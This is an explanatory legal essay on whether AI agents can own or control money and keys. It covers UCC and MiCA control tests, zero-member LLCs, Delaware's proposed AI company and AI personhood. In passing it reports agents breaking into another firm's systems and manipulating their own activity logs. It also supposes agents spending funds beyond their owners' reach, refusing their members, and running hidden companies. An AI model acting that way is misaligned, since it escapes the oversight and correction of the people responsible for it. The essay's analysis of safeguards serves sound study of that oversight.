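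Suppose five named guardians each hold a key, and any three of them can halt the agent. If each has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that too few can respond is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. If each has a 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are, and could abuse their keys together, is also about 0.9%. Both figures assume the guardians are independent of each other, so they are too optimistic if the guardians are all friends of the deployer. Marino and Juels suggest that some of the signatures could come from trusted AI agents, but if those agents use similar models, one deceptive message might fool several of them.

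Guardians need not make an agent less sovereign. Hu and Rong's definition requires only that no *single* party can override the agent, and here the guardians can do so only if they agree. An agent could therefore be safe from a greedy deployer or a dishonest host and still have people who can stop it. Safety and sovereignty are compatible in this case, though Hu and Rong's account can make them seem like opposites.

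The guardians' powers can be limited too. They might be able to pause payments but not redirect them, so they could stop a theft but not take the money themselves. A pause could expire after three days unless they renewed it, so they couldn't shut the agent down by forgetting to lift it. They could still keep renewing it until the agent ran out of computing, so the agent would depend on their good faith. Without guardians, the agent would have to avoid ever making a serious mistake, which would be hard for current models.

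All of these safeguards limit what the agent can do with its money or accounts. They don't stop it from doing harm through a free service, so somebody also needs to be able to cut off its computing or its model. Most of the safeguards also have to be in place before the agent receives any money. If the contract that holds its funds has no owner and can't be changed, nobody can add a guardian after something goes wrong.

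## Does the law treat control of a key as ownership or as custody?

A court can decide who owns money even if no person can move it. The main legal texts on digital assets treat the power to use a private key as a matter of fact, like a valet's control of a diner's car. That power can be evidence of ownership or of custody, but it doesn't establish either by itself.

### Control in property law

In the United States, this is mostly state law. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model code of commercial law that each state enacts for itself. Its Article 12 covers "controllable electronic records", a category that includes most cryptocurrency. The definition of control is in section 12-105, and Illinois General Assembly's *Control of controllable electronic record* has the same wording as New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*. A person has control if the record,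 or the system that stores it, gives that person three powers:

- to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the asset
- to prevent others from enjoying it
- to transfer control to someone else

The second and third powers must be exclusive. The person must also be able to identify itself as having the powers, which it can do with a cryptographic key.

An anonymous keyholder can therefore have control, but only if the keyholder is a person. The UCC's definition of "person" includes individuals, corporations, trusts and governments, and ends with "any other legal or commercial entity". An AI agent probably wouldn't qualify as a commercial entity even if it had customers, because courts usually read a catch-all phrase in line with the items before it, and all of those can already own property and be sued.

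Article 12 mostly leaves who owns an asset to other law. The main exception is that a buyer takes the asset free of other people's claims if they pay for it in good faith, get control of it and don't know of those claims. So a thief who copies a private key has control but not ownership, yet an innocent buyer from the thief can become the owner.

Control matters most to lenders. Croke Fairchild's *Control Is the New Possession* (2026) describes control as a way to "perfect" a security interest, or make a claim on collateral hold up against other creditors. A lender can't get control of money that only an agent can move.

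The UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law (2023), an intergovernmental body's non-binding guide for legislators, use almost the same test. They too define control as something a *person* has and treat it as a matter of fact. They leave the question of who has property rights in the asset mostly to national law, but they also protect innocent buyers.

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: physical things, and rights that a court can enforce, such as a debt. Cryptocurrency is neither. The UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* has one operative section, which provides that fitting neither category does not by itself stop something from being the object of property rights. According to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, this follows the direction of recent cases and removes the remaining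 uncertainty.

The Act adds to the things that can be owned, but it doesn't mention control or define who can be an owner. Property rights still need a holder, which under English law can only be a human being or a body such as a company.

English law on control comes from outside the Act. The Law Commission, which recommended the Act, defined control in 2023 as the ability to use a thing and to exclude others from it or give them access (JD Supra's *Law Commission's final report on digital assets*). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts, published guidance in March 2026 on how control works in practice. Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) notes that this guidance is not binding and covers private keys, smart contracts, and exchanges that hold assets for customers. The stated purpose of the UKJT's *Report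 on Control of Digital Assets* is to help identify an asset's legal or equitable owner, which would be unnecessary if the controller were always the owner.

An agent's best argument in English law comes from *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't return them. The court held that the boy had a right to the jewel against everyone except its true owner. The Law Commission calls control the functional equivalent of possession, so someone who controls an unclaimed digital coin might have a similar right. But an agent can't use this rule, even if nobody else has a better claim, because it isn't a legal person and so can't bring a case.

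### Who counts as a custodian?

Regulators are more interested in whether a business is handling other people's money. The United States has no single definition of a cryptocurrency custodian. Banking, securities and state regulators all have their own rules. The best-known test of what a keyholder can do comes from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, which uses it to decide whether a wallet business is a "money transmitter". Covington's *FinCEN Issues Guidance to Synthesize Regulatory Framework for Virtual Currency* (2019) lists its four factors:

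- who owns the money
- where it is stored
- whether the owner deals directly with the payment system
- whether the intermediary has "total independent control" of the money

A company that holds customers' keys and makes payments for them is a money transmitter. Morgan Lewis' *FinCEN Issues Guidance on Cryptos* (2019) explains that the company has total independent control of the money, even though its contract lets it access the money only on the owner's instructions. The company's abilities therefore matter more than its promises. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, quotes a passage of FinCEN's guidance under which a company that only adds a second signature to the owner's does not have total independent control.

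The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) defines custody as the "safekeeping or controlling, on behalf of clients" of crypto-assets or the means of access to them, including private keys. A client must be a natural or legal person. MiCA does not cover unique tokens, so it presumably excludes an agent's entry in a registry such as ERC-8004.

A custodian has duties but doesn't own the assets it holds. *Article 75*, published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, sets out these duties. A custodian must keep clients' assets apart from its own, so that its creditors can't take them if it fails. If it loses $10,000 of a client's stablecoins through its own fault, it owes the client up to their market value at the time of the loss. It must also keep a register of each client's holdings and have procedures for returning them.

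Sources disagree about how to treat keys that are split among several parties. The law firm Ganado argues in *Custody under MiCA* that a company can have control if it can approve or block transactions, including through a share of a key. Dfns, which sells split-key wallets and so has an interest in the answer, argues in *Custodial or Non-Custodial* that a software provider is not a custodian if only the user can authorise transactions. It cites guidance from the French regulator, whose signs of custody include being able to transfer the assets and having wallets that contain private keys.

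MiCA's preamble partly supports each side. It allows clients to keep control of assets in custody, so a custodian need not have sole control. But it also excludes companies that only provide hardware or software for wallets that customers control themselves. Ganado's reading is somewhat more persuasive for a company that keeps a share of the key on its own servers, because that company does more than provide software.

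### Applying the tests to an agent's wallet

None of these texts mentions AI agents, so the entries below are inferences. They assume that the deployer owns the money and that nobody has broken into the TEE.

| Party | Control under section 12-105? | US money transmitter? | Custodian under MiCA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer who can approve upgrades alone | Probably | No, for its own money | No, for its own money |
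| Deployer who cannot change the program | No | No | No |
| TEE host | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Holder of one share of a split key | Shared control, if every share is necessary | No, if it only adds an authorisation | Disputed |
| The agent | No | No | No |

If a deployer can approve a new version of the program that releases the key, it can get access to the money. The agent is not a person, so the deployer isn't sharing its power with anyone, and section 12-105 presumes that such powers are exclusive. A court might object that the deployer has no power over the money until it changes the program.

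A deployer who cannot change the program has probably given up control, though not ownership. But the UCC lets a person have control through another person who acknowledges holding the asset on their behalf. This works if a wallet company holds the key, but not if only the agent does, because the agent is not a legal person.

A TEE host can stop the agent from spending by switching off the machine, but it can't spend the money itself, so it lacks two of the three powers. Its position under MiCA is less clear, because safekeeping counts as custody even without control, as when a bank stores a customer's locked box that it can't open. A host that sells secure storage for agents' keys might therefore be a custodian, while a host that only rents out computing is less likely to be one. If the host extracts the key with a cheap device, it gains control in fact but no right to the money.

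Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a share of a key, and a payment needs both shares. Each has control under section 12-105, because a power can be exclusive even when two people share it. If Alice needs Bob's share but Bob can pay without hers, only Bob has control. Alice also lacks control if Bob transferred the asset to her and kept a share that she needs. The section is less clear about a key that any two of three people can use, because Alice needs one of the other two, but not a specific one.

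However well its key is protected, an agent fails every test because it has no legal form. MiCA applies to "certain other undertakings" as well as to persons, but an undertaking without legal personality may provide crypto-asset services only if its legal form protects third parties as well as a company's would.

MiCA's custody rules may not apply to people who hold shares of a key for an agent with no deployer, because the agent can't be a client.

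### An agent with $10,000 and no deployer

Heron Ltd, an imaginary English company, launches a research agent in a TEE and gives up every means of changing the agent's program. Customers pay the agent $10,000 in Tether's stablecoin, USDT. Heron then goes out of business owing $20,000: $17,500 to lenders and suppliers, $1,000 to the host, and $1,500 to a customer whose report never arrived.

The claims depend on who owned the money when it arrived, and that was probably Heron. A company that does business through a machine is a party to the resulting contracts. In 1971, the English Court of Appeal treated an offer made by an automatic ticket machine as the car park's own. The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, similarly call software used this way a "tool" of whoever uses it. Applying the same rule to an agent that finds its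 own customers and sets its own prices is an inference, but a court would have little reason to decide otherwise, since the customers would then have no one to enforce their contracts against.

If a liquidator winds up Heron before it is dissolved, the $10,000 goes into the pool for its creditors. Leaving aside fees and taxes, some of which are paid first, each creditor would get 50 cents on the dollar. The lenders and suppliers would together get $8,750, the host $500 and the disappointed customer $750. This order of payment is settled law, provided the money was Heron's.

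Suppose instead that Heron's directors stop filing accounts and the registrar dissolves the company while the money is still in the wallet. Under the Companies Act 2006, whatever Heron owned passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia* (ownerless property). A creditor can then ask a court to restore the company, usually within six years, and claim against it. In Delaware, a dissolved corporation continues for at least three years to settle its affairs, and a court can appoint someone to deal with what is left. Neither system leaves a period when the money has no owner and the agent could claim it.

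Running the machine gives the host no right to the wallet. The host is an ordinary creditor for the $1,000 it is owed, unless its contract gives it a stronger claim. It might try to keep the agent's files until someone pays, as a garage can keep a car until the owner pays for repairs. But in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal refused a database manager that right, because nobody can physically possess electronic data. A host might now argue that control should count as possession, but the Act of 2025 doesn't provide for this.

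Customers who got their reports have no claim, and the one who didn't is an ordinary creditor. A customer whom the agent defrauded may be better off, because English courts can treat stolen money as still belonging to the victim, who then comes ahead of the creditors if she can trace it. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), the High Court accepted that USDT can be property and that a victim can in principle trace it, although the claimant failed to trace his own.

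The tax authority may be one of Heron's creditors, and the Crown owns whatever is left at dissolution. The Crown can't sign a payment either, but it could ask Tether to freeze the tokens and issue replacements, with a court order if necessary. If the agent had earned ether on Ethereum's main network instead, there would be no issuer to ask. The Crown can disclaim property it doesn't want, and might well disclaim a wallet that nobody can open, but that would not make the agent the owner.

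The agent has no claim because a claim is a right, and only a person can hold one. It can't appear before the liquidator or ask a court to protect the wallet. Nobody owed it the $10,000, even though the customers sent the money to its address. A thief who took the money would wrong its owner, not the agent.

But the agent, which has no right to the money, could still spend it all before the people with rights to it act. At $293 a month, the cost of the small agent in the earlier budget, $10,000 would last 34 months, well within the six years in which creditors can restore the company. Under the American rule protecting innocent buyers, a new host that knows nothing of Heron would keep the rent it was paid. English law is less certain because the Act of 2025 has no such rule for cryptocurrency.

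Heron could have avoided much of this by keeping the power to approve upgrades. A liquidator takes over a company's powers along with its assets, so Heron's liquidator could then have approved a version of the program that paid the creditors. Lenders to such a company would be wise to insist that it keep this power, because an agent that is independent of its deployer is also independent of the deployer's creditors.

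### Weights and memory

A coin is *rivalrous*, meaning that one person's use prevents another's. This was part of the Law Commission's argument that cryptocurrency should count as property. Weights can be copied, so they fit poorly into the new English category of property and under section 12-105, which requires the power to exclude others. The rights that matter come from copyright, trade-secret law, contracts and data protection.

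The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, because engineers choose the data and the training method but an automatic process produces the numbers. Any copyright in the weights would belong to a person or company. In *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was an AI system, because American law requires a human author. Notes that an agent writes for its memory may therefore have no copyright owner in the United States if no human contributed enough to them.

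**Trade secret law** suits private weights better, because it protects valuable information that somebody has taken reasonable steps, such as encryption, to keep secret. The EU's 2016 directive defines the holder of a trade secret as a natural or legal person "lawfully controlling" it. If a developer trains weights inside a TEE and can never read them, there may be no person who controls them, and therefore no holder to sue a thief. This is an inference from the definition, but hiding the weights from everyone could weaken their legal protection. A developer who keeps the right to decide how the weights are used would have a stronger case.

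**Licences.** Permission to use a model goes to whoever accepts the terms. Meta's Llama licences, for example, are for people and organisations and can't be transferred. If Heron's agent runs on Llama, it can probably keep running after Heron is dissolved, but the licence doesn't pass to the agent, and Meta might have nobody to pursue for unlicensed use except the host. With a hosted model, the account belongs to the customer who agreed to the terms, and the provider could close it when that customer ceases to exist.

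An agent's memory may include customers' names, addresses and complaints. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the living people this data describes the right to see it and, in many cases, have it deleted. The "controller" must respond to their requests. Under the GDPR, this is the person or body that decides why and how to use the data, whether or not it has the decryption key.

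Suppose a customer asks Heron to delete her records while the company still exists. Heron decided that the agent would store them, so it is very likely the controller. If the program can't delete them and Heron can't change the program, that doesn't excuse Heron, because it should have built in deletion before launch.

After Heron is dissolved, it may be hard to find any controller. A regulator could still order the host to wipe the agent's disk, which the host can do without being able to read it. But the regulator would also have to find every other storage host that kept a copy.

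## Can an AI agent hold property through a company?

Heron Ltd could own the $10,000 in its agent's wallet because a company is a legal person, but the agent could not. The simplest way to give an agent the use of property is to set up a company to own it, much as Andy Ayrey set up a foundation for Truth Terminal. The company owns the wallet, rents the server and sues customers who don't pay, while the agent decides what the company does.

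Business law limits how many of those decisions a machine can make. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human beings, and an English company needs at least one human director. A limited liability company (LLC), a common form for small American businesses, is more flexible. Its owners, called members, write an operating agreement and can arrange the management almost however they like. They could agree that the LLC will follow a particular program's decisions about what to buy, sell and pay, but they could later rewrite the agreement and dismiss the program. An agent running the LLC would be free of the members' control only if the LLC had no members.

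### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that this is possible in parts of the United States. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as a named program decides.
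3. She transfers money or other property to the LLC.
4. She resigns as a member.

The LLC still owns the property, nobody owns the LLC, and the operating agreement still directs it to follow the program.

The plan depends on step 4. Under the model LLC statute of 2006, which many states have adopted with changes, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But an operating agreement can override most of the statute's rules, and the 90-day limit isn't on the list of exceptions. Bayern infers that the agreement in step 2 could cancel the limit. For states that require a member, he proposes that the founder create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave. Each company would then have a member, but no human would be a member of either.

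The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). An operating agreement is an agreement among a company's members, so it is odd for it to keep governing a company that has none. A defender of Bayern can reply that the model statute binds the company itself to the agreement. A bigger problem for Bayern is that the 90-day rule exists to give a dead owner's heirs time to find a successor, and a judge may well doubt that legislators meant to let anyone leave a company without members indefinitely. State laws also differ, and Delaware's LLC statute normally requires the last member's representative to agree to continue the company and to bring in a new member.

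Bayern is more persuasive than his critics about the text of the statutes but less persuasive about what legislators intended. Because his case rests on statutory wording rather than a court's decision, it would be unwise to put much money into a memberless LLC on that basis. Even if he is right, the LLC would own the money, and the agent would have no more right to it than a chief executive has to her employer's money.

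Daniel Gervais and John Nay took up the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (*Science*, 2023). They argue that several states have no clear legal barrier to a company run by an AI, according to Stan's summary in *Delaware AIC* (2026). This is a weaker claim than that the law permits it. In January 2026, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought that agentic AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the process, GovTech reports. Bayern's procedure avoids that difficulty because a human does the paperwork and then leaves the company.

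### LoPucki's warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that programs could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. He expected such companies to do best at crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. A company would also help a program conceal itself, because a supplier who sees a registered business name has no reason to doubt that a human is in charge.

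LoPucki doubted that any government could stop programs from running companies. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. If one government banned companies run by programs, such a company could move its registration to a jurisdiction that allowed it, and jurisdictions compete for registration fees.

His warning applies even without the memberless LLC, because a program has nearly the same freedom if a human member signs the forms and never looks at the company again. His point about competition also looks stronger now than in 2018. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) puts Delaware's income from company fees and taxes at more than $2 billion, about a third of the state's revenue, and describes Texas and Nevada as direct rivals for that business. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that the investor Mark Cuban has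 urged any governor who wants revenue to let people incorporate "using an AI agent and stablecoins", saying that the "first to market makes a killing".

In May 2026, the maker of an agent called Manfred claimed that the agent had set up a company in Ohio. An Ohio LLC needs a person or an existing organisation to sign its founding document, and a statutory agent who agrees to accept legal papers. To get a federal tax number, it must normally also name an individual as its responsible party. So a valid company would have at least one human behind it, even if Manfred filled in every form. The signatures on the state filing would be better evidence of who that was than the maker's account. Unless that person has resigned as Bayern proposes, this is an ordinary company that uses an AI agent.

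### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is considering the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a type of company designed to have an AI manager. The state's legislature asked its AI Commission to draft rules for a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which selected businesses operate under supervision and are exempt from some regulations (Delaware News). By December 2025, Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a group to work on the AIC structure (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025).

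Sources disagree about when the state announced the result. Fasken gives June 2026, and most others give July. The bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and names no sponsor. Jenkins (2026) criticised the plan on a corporate-law website on 8 July, six days before Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay presented it in *Fortune*. Most people probably mean the *Fortune* piece when they refer to the announcement.

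| Feature | Rule in the draft of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Owner | A single member |
| Manager | An AI agent that the member designates |
| Purpose | Anything lawful except banking |
| Capital | At least a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets |
| Activity log | The AI manager must document every action in a signed record |
| Customers | Organisations only, after a disclosure |
| Time limit | 24 months for each trial, within a 30-month programme |
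| Shutdown | The Secretary of State can suspend a trial and order the company dissolved |

An AIC's member must be another company. Fasken and others describe the member as either a company or a human, and the chapter on AICs allows a human, but the chapter on the sandbox takes priority and admits only organisations formed in Delaware.

Before dealing with a customer, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the law limits the member's liability, when the trial will end and where to complain. It must also state that Delaware does not endorse it. Its name must include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for, which removes some of the concealment that worried LoPucki. But these rules only help organisations that choose to deal with it. If the agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital gets no warning and no chance to refuse.

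Later accounts describe features that the June draft doesn't contain. According to Fasken, each AIC would have limits encoded in its software and would check every action against them before taking it. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) adds that an attorney would review the logs. It also says that AICs would be excluded from financial services, whereas the June draft excludes them from banking. The drafters may have changed the text since June or may intend to put these requirements in the sandbox's rules.

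### Money in the bank

If the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $50,000, an AIC that owes $20,000 needs more than $70,000 in total assets, including at least $50,000 in cash or cash equivalents. An AIC must also have enough capital for its line of business, be able to stay in business, and pay its debts on time.

"Cash" means money, currency and unrestricted bank deposits, and cash equivalents are securities that mature within three months. The draft doesn't mention cryptocurrency. Ether fits neither definition, and a stablecoin probably doesn't either, so an AIC with $500,000 in Tether's USDT and an empty bank account would probably fail the reserve requirement. The agent could spend the working money with its private key, but the reserve that protects creditors would have to be held somewhere the key doesn't control. Cuban's company, by contrast, runs on stablecoins.

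### How strong is the liability shield?

As in an ordinary LLC, the member would not owe the company's debts merely because it is the member. But people who sue companies sometimes argue that the owner should pay because the company was only the owner's instrument or was acting as the owner's legal agent. Under the draft, neither argument would be enough on its own if the AIC had adequate capital at the time.

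The member would lose this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. "Wilful" is broader here than usual because it includes conduct that the person should have known was illegal. A separate provision preserves other legal claims based on the member's own conduct, so a court could still hold the member responsible for carelessly deploying an agent that had already hacked somebody.

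Another provision might remove most of the member's protection from liability. The member must contribute whatever is necessary to keep the company adequately capitalised, and the company's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $100,000 causes $5 million of damage to the hospital. Its debts now exceed its assets, so it is no longer adequately capitalised. Read literally, the provision would make the member pay the whole $5 million. A court might read the duty more narrowly, since otherwise limited liability would mean very little, but the drafters ought to settle the question before anyone votes. Jenkins reports that Ann Lipton, who writes for a blog by business-law professors, also questions whether the AIC would give owners the protection its drafters intend.

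Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended, but an AIC may have no human who knew anything. The draft law would therefore presume that the company knew any fact its agent has stored or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. If the agent is a language model trained on much of the internet, the company would be presumed to know an enormous amount. Fasken says it is uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

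### The case for the AIC and the objections

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Fortune* that software has begun to make contracts and pay suppliers, and that the law has admitted new kinds of actors before (*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). They would rather bring this activity into an established legal framework than try to prohibit it (PYMNTS, *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*). Testing the AIC would give lawmakers evidence about how such businesses behave. According to Fasken, supporters also fear that without a test, the business will go offshore, beyond the reach of American regulators.

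Nay has a business interest in the plan. He founded and runs Norm Ai, which encodes laws and regulations into AI systems and leads the partnership developing the AIC. Delaware paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September 2026, according to Delaware Public Media. That sum is small, but a law requiring AI-run companies to check and record their actions could bring Norm Ai many customers. Patibanda-Sanchez also has an interest, since her department registers companies and she would run the sandbox. Stan points out that it is awkward for these two people to make the public case for the plan.

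Critics mostly object to the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the *Financial Times* that the most likely outcome was "an overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed reason for it, according to TechRadar. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, expects the protection to encourage the use of riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define where liability falls, not to block it (WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*). But the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that it does seek to protect owners from liability for what the AI might do. Whether the shield is too generous depends largely on the duty to add capital, which remains unresolved.

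David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". His first objection is strong, because an ordinary Delaware LLC can already use an agent to run its business, with limited liability, no minimum capital and no activity log. The AIC's owner would get more certainty about limited liability, and possibly exemptions from licensing rules, in return for much closer supervision. Careful companies might accept those terms, but reckless ones would form an LLC instead, so the sandbox could end up testing the agents that least need supervision.

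Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the harm these companies might cause. He also told WHYY that it was unclear who would get into the sandbox. The draft gives that decision to a committee that includes the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, but the only dangerous line of business it excludes is banking. According to Fasken, human managers avoid wrongdoing partly because they fear prison, dismissal and disgrace. An AI manager has no career to lose, and under this draft its owner may have only limited money at stake.

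**Escaped agents.** Much of the drafting took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee on the sandbox, says such incidents involve technical sandboxes, whereas Delaware's is a legal one. He compares the difference to that between a firewall and a fire code. He is right, but the legal sandbox relies on a log that the agent itself writes, and Fasken notes that agents have manipulated records in recent incidents. Recording the log on a blockchain would not correct an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

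Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate-governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore the idea because so many companies register there. This is a good reason to study AI-run companies, but not necessarily to give their owners extra protection.

### Congress steps in

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, with concerns that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". He was also concerned that hidden interests might use the rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November (WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies*).

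An election was days away, and Meyer dismissed the timing as political. The Democrats then won control of the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Comer should therefore lose the chair in January, and his successor will decide whether to pursue the inquiry. Burns, the Democratic representative, thinks the larger risk for Delaware is that Congress takes over corporate law altogether.

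The bill has not yet reached the legislature. According to Krista Griffith, a state representative on the subcommittee, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft at the end of October and had not sent it to Meyer or to lawmakers. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, still described it as under consideration on 19 November, and Fasken expected it to wait for the session that begins in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC, it would need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house, which is 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

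### When the member, the state and the agent disagree

The June draft contains no rule about private keys or wallets. An AIC could own a wallet while its agent signs the payments, though problems would arise if someone wanted to use the money for something else. The agent could presumably use the same key to sign its activity log.

Suppose a company called Plover AIC has $60,000 in the bank and $40,000 of ether in a wallet. Its member, Marsh LLC, wants to withdraw the ether, but the agent has decided to spend it on computing.

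Marsh has a stronger legal position than the agent. Under the draft, either Marsh, as the member, or the agent can decide to pay money out to Marsh, provided Plover keeps adequate capital. Marsh can also retrain the agent or dissolve Plover. The agent can't go to court about any of this. In the draft, the company owns the assets and only the member can sue in its name, although WHYY reported that the agent would be able to own assets and file lawsuits. Marsh owes Plover duties of loyalty and care, but if Marsh cheats Plover, normally only Marsh can bring Plover's claim.

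The Secretary of State could suspend the trial and order Plover's dissolution immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe that Marsh was breaking the law or harming Delaware's interests. Marsh could appeal to the sandbox committee, which she chairs, but the draft allows no further appeal. A court could separately dissolve Plover at the request of a creditor or the Attorney General, for example if the company ran short of capital. Marsh would receive whatever remained after Plover had paid its debts.

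These rules settle who should get the ether. The wallet determines whether they can.

| Who can sign for the ether? | Marsh wants to withdraw it | The state orders dissolution | The agent refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh has an owner's key; the agent's key has a spending limit | Marsh moves it | Marsh, or a receiver whom a court appoints, collects it | Marsh overrules the agent |
| The agent alone, but Marsh can approve upgrades | Marsh installs a version that pays | Marsh or the receiver does the same | The agent loses, unless it spends the ether first |
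| The agent alone, and nobody can change its program | Marsh has the right but no means | The receiver can stop the machine but can't collect the ether | The ether stays in the wallet, or the agent spends it |

The last arrangement might still qualify for the sandbox. Applicants must swear that they can terminate the agent, and Marsh could do so by unplugging the machine. But then no one, including Plover's creditors, could recover the $40,000. The drafters could prevent this by requiring the member to keep a recovery key, or by excluding from the company's capital any asset that only the agent can move.

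An AIC also can't outlive its member in the way Bayern imagined, because it dissolves as soon as it has no member. One AIC can't be the member of another, which blocks the simplest version of his two-company loop. But the draft doesn't expressly stop Plover from buying Marsh. The two companies would then own each other, and no human would own either. The committee could probably end such a trial as contrary to public policy, but it would be safer for the draft to forbid the arrangement expressly.

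A rival proposal, the "A-corp", has a similar structure, with human owners and AI managers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents need resources, above all computing, and that a company would make those resources visible to the law. The state would publicly record the human owners, and courts could confiscate the company's assets. This works for a bank account or a contract with a data centre, but less well for ether, because a court can identify the wallet and still be unable to move the money. An agent can also instantly create another wallet and leave it off the company's books.

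Owners therefore need a reason to register their agents and report what the agents hold. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes limited liability as that reason, and courts could withdraw it from owners who abuse it. The threat of losing it should deter an owner like Marsh, which has assets of its own to protect, but it would not deter an agent whose last owner has resigned.

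## Should an AI system be a legal person that can own property?

In an AIC or an A-corp, the company owns the money that its agent manages. Some scholars would let an AI system own money directly, which would require the law to treat it as a legal person. Legal persons don't all have the same rights, so an AI system could be one without having all the rights of a human being.

### A bundle of rights and duties

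In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for somebody else, and separately whether it could claim constitutional rights such as freedom from slavery. An AI might make a poor trustee because it lacks the judgement to handle unforeseen events, or because it can't compensate a beneficiary whose savings it loses. Solum pointed out that insurance could cover such losses. The constitutional claim raises harder questions about consciousness, feelings and free will, so an AI could qualify as a trustee without having any constitutional rights.

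The legal philosopher Visa Kurki develops this approach in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), which treats personhood as a cluster of separable elements. The passive elements include owning property, being protected from violence and not being anyone's property. The active ones include making contracts and being legally responsible for wrongs. A newborn baby has the passive elements without the active ones, so she can inherit a house but can't sell it. Enslaved people in America were in nearly the reverse position, because courts punished them for crimes while the law denied them almost every right.

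| | Can it own property? | Who makes its contracts? | Can it use a private key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | Yes | A guardian, within limits | No |
| Company | Yes | Its directors and staff | Yes, through people or software |
| New Zealand's Whanganui River | Yes | Two human representatives | Only through them |
| Agent with its key in a TEE | No | Nobody on its behalf; a contract it arranges binds its deployer | Yes |

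The river has been a legal person since 2017 and owns parts of its own bed, although it has no aims and has never signed anything. So holding a key isn't necessary for ownership, and the last row shows that it isn't sufficient either.

### What the law says now

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tested the status of AI in several countries by naming his machines as inventors and authors. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an inventor must be a human being. Thaler had claimed the patent for himself, not for his machine, DABUS. He argued that he owned DABUS and therefore its inventions, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court refused to extend that rule from physical things to inventions, so owning DABUS didn't entitle Thaler to a patent, and nobody got one.

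In the American copyright case *Thaler v Perlmutter* (2025), the court relied partly on property law. The Copyright Act gives a copyright first to the author, and the court reasoned that a machine can't be an author because it can't own anything. The judges assumed this incapacity, and Thaler had not asked them to change it. The decision is good evidence of what American judges assume, but it contains no argument about what the law should be.

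Some American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a sentence that also covers animals and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants or the weather.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from managing companies or owning property, including digital assets. Anything an AI system produced or managed, including the coins in an agent's wallet, would belong to the people or organisations responsible for it. Missouri legislators have introduced a similar bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act.

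In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission of England and Wales raised legal personality for some AI systems as a potentially radical option, but made no recommendation. It was concerned that an autonomous system might cause harm for which no person was liable.

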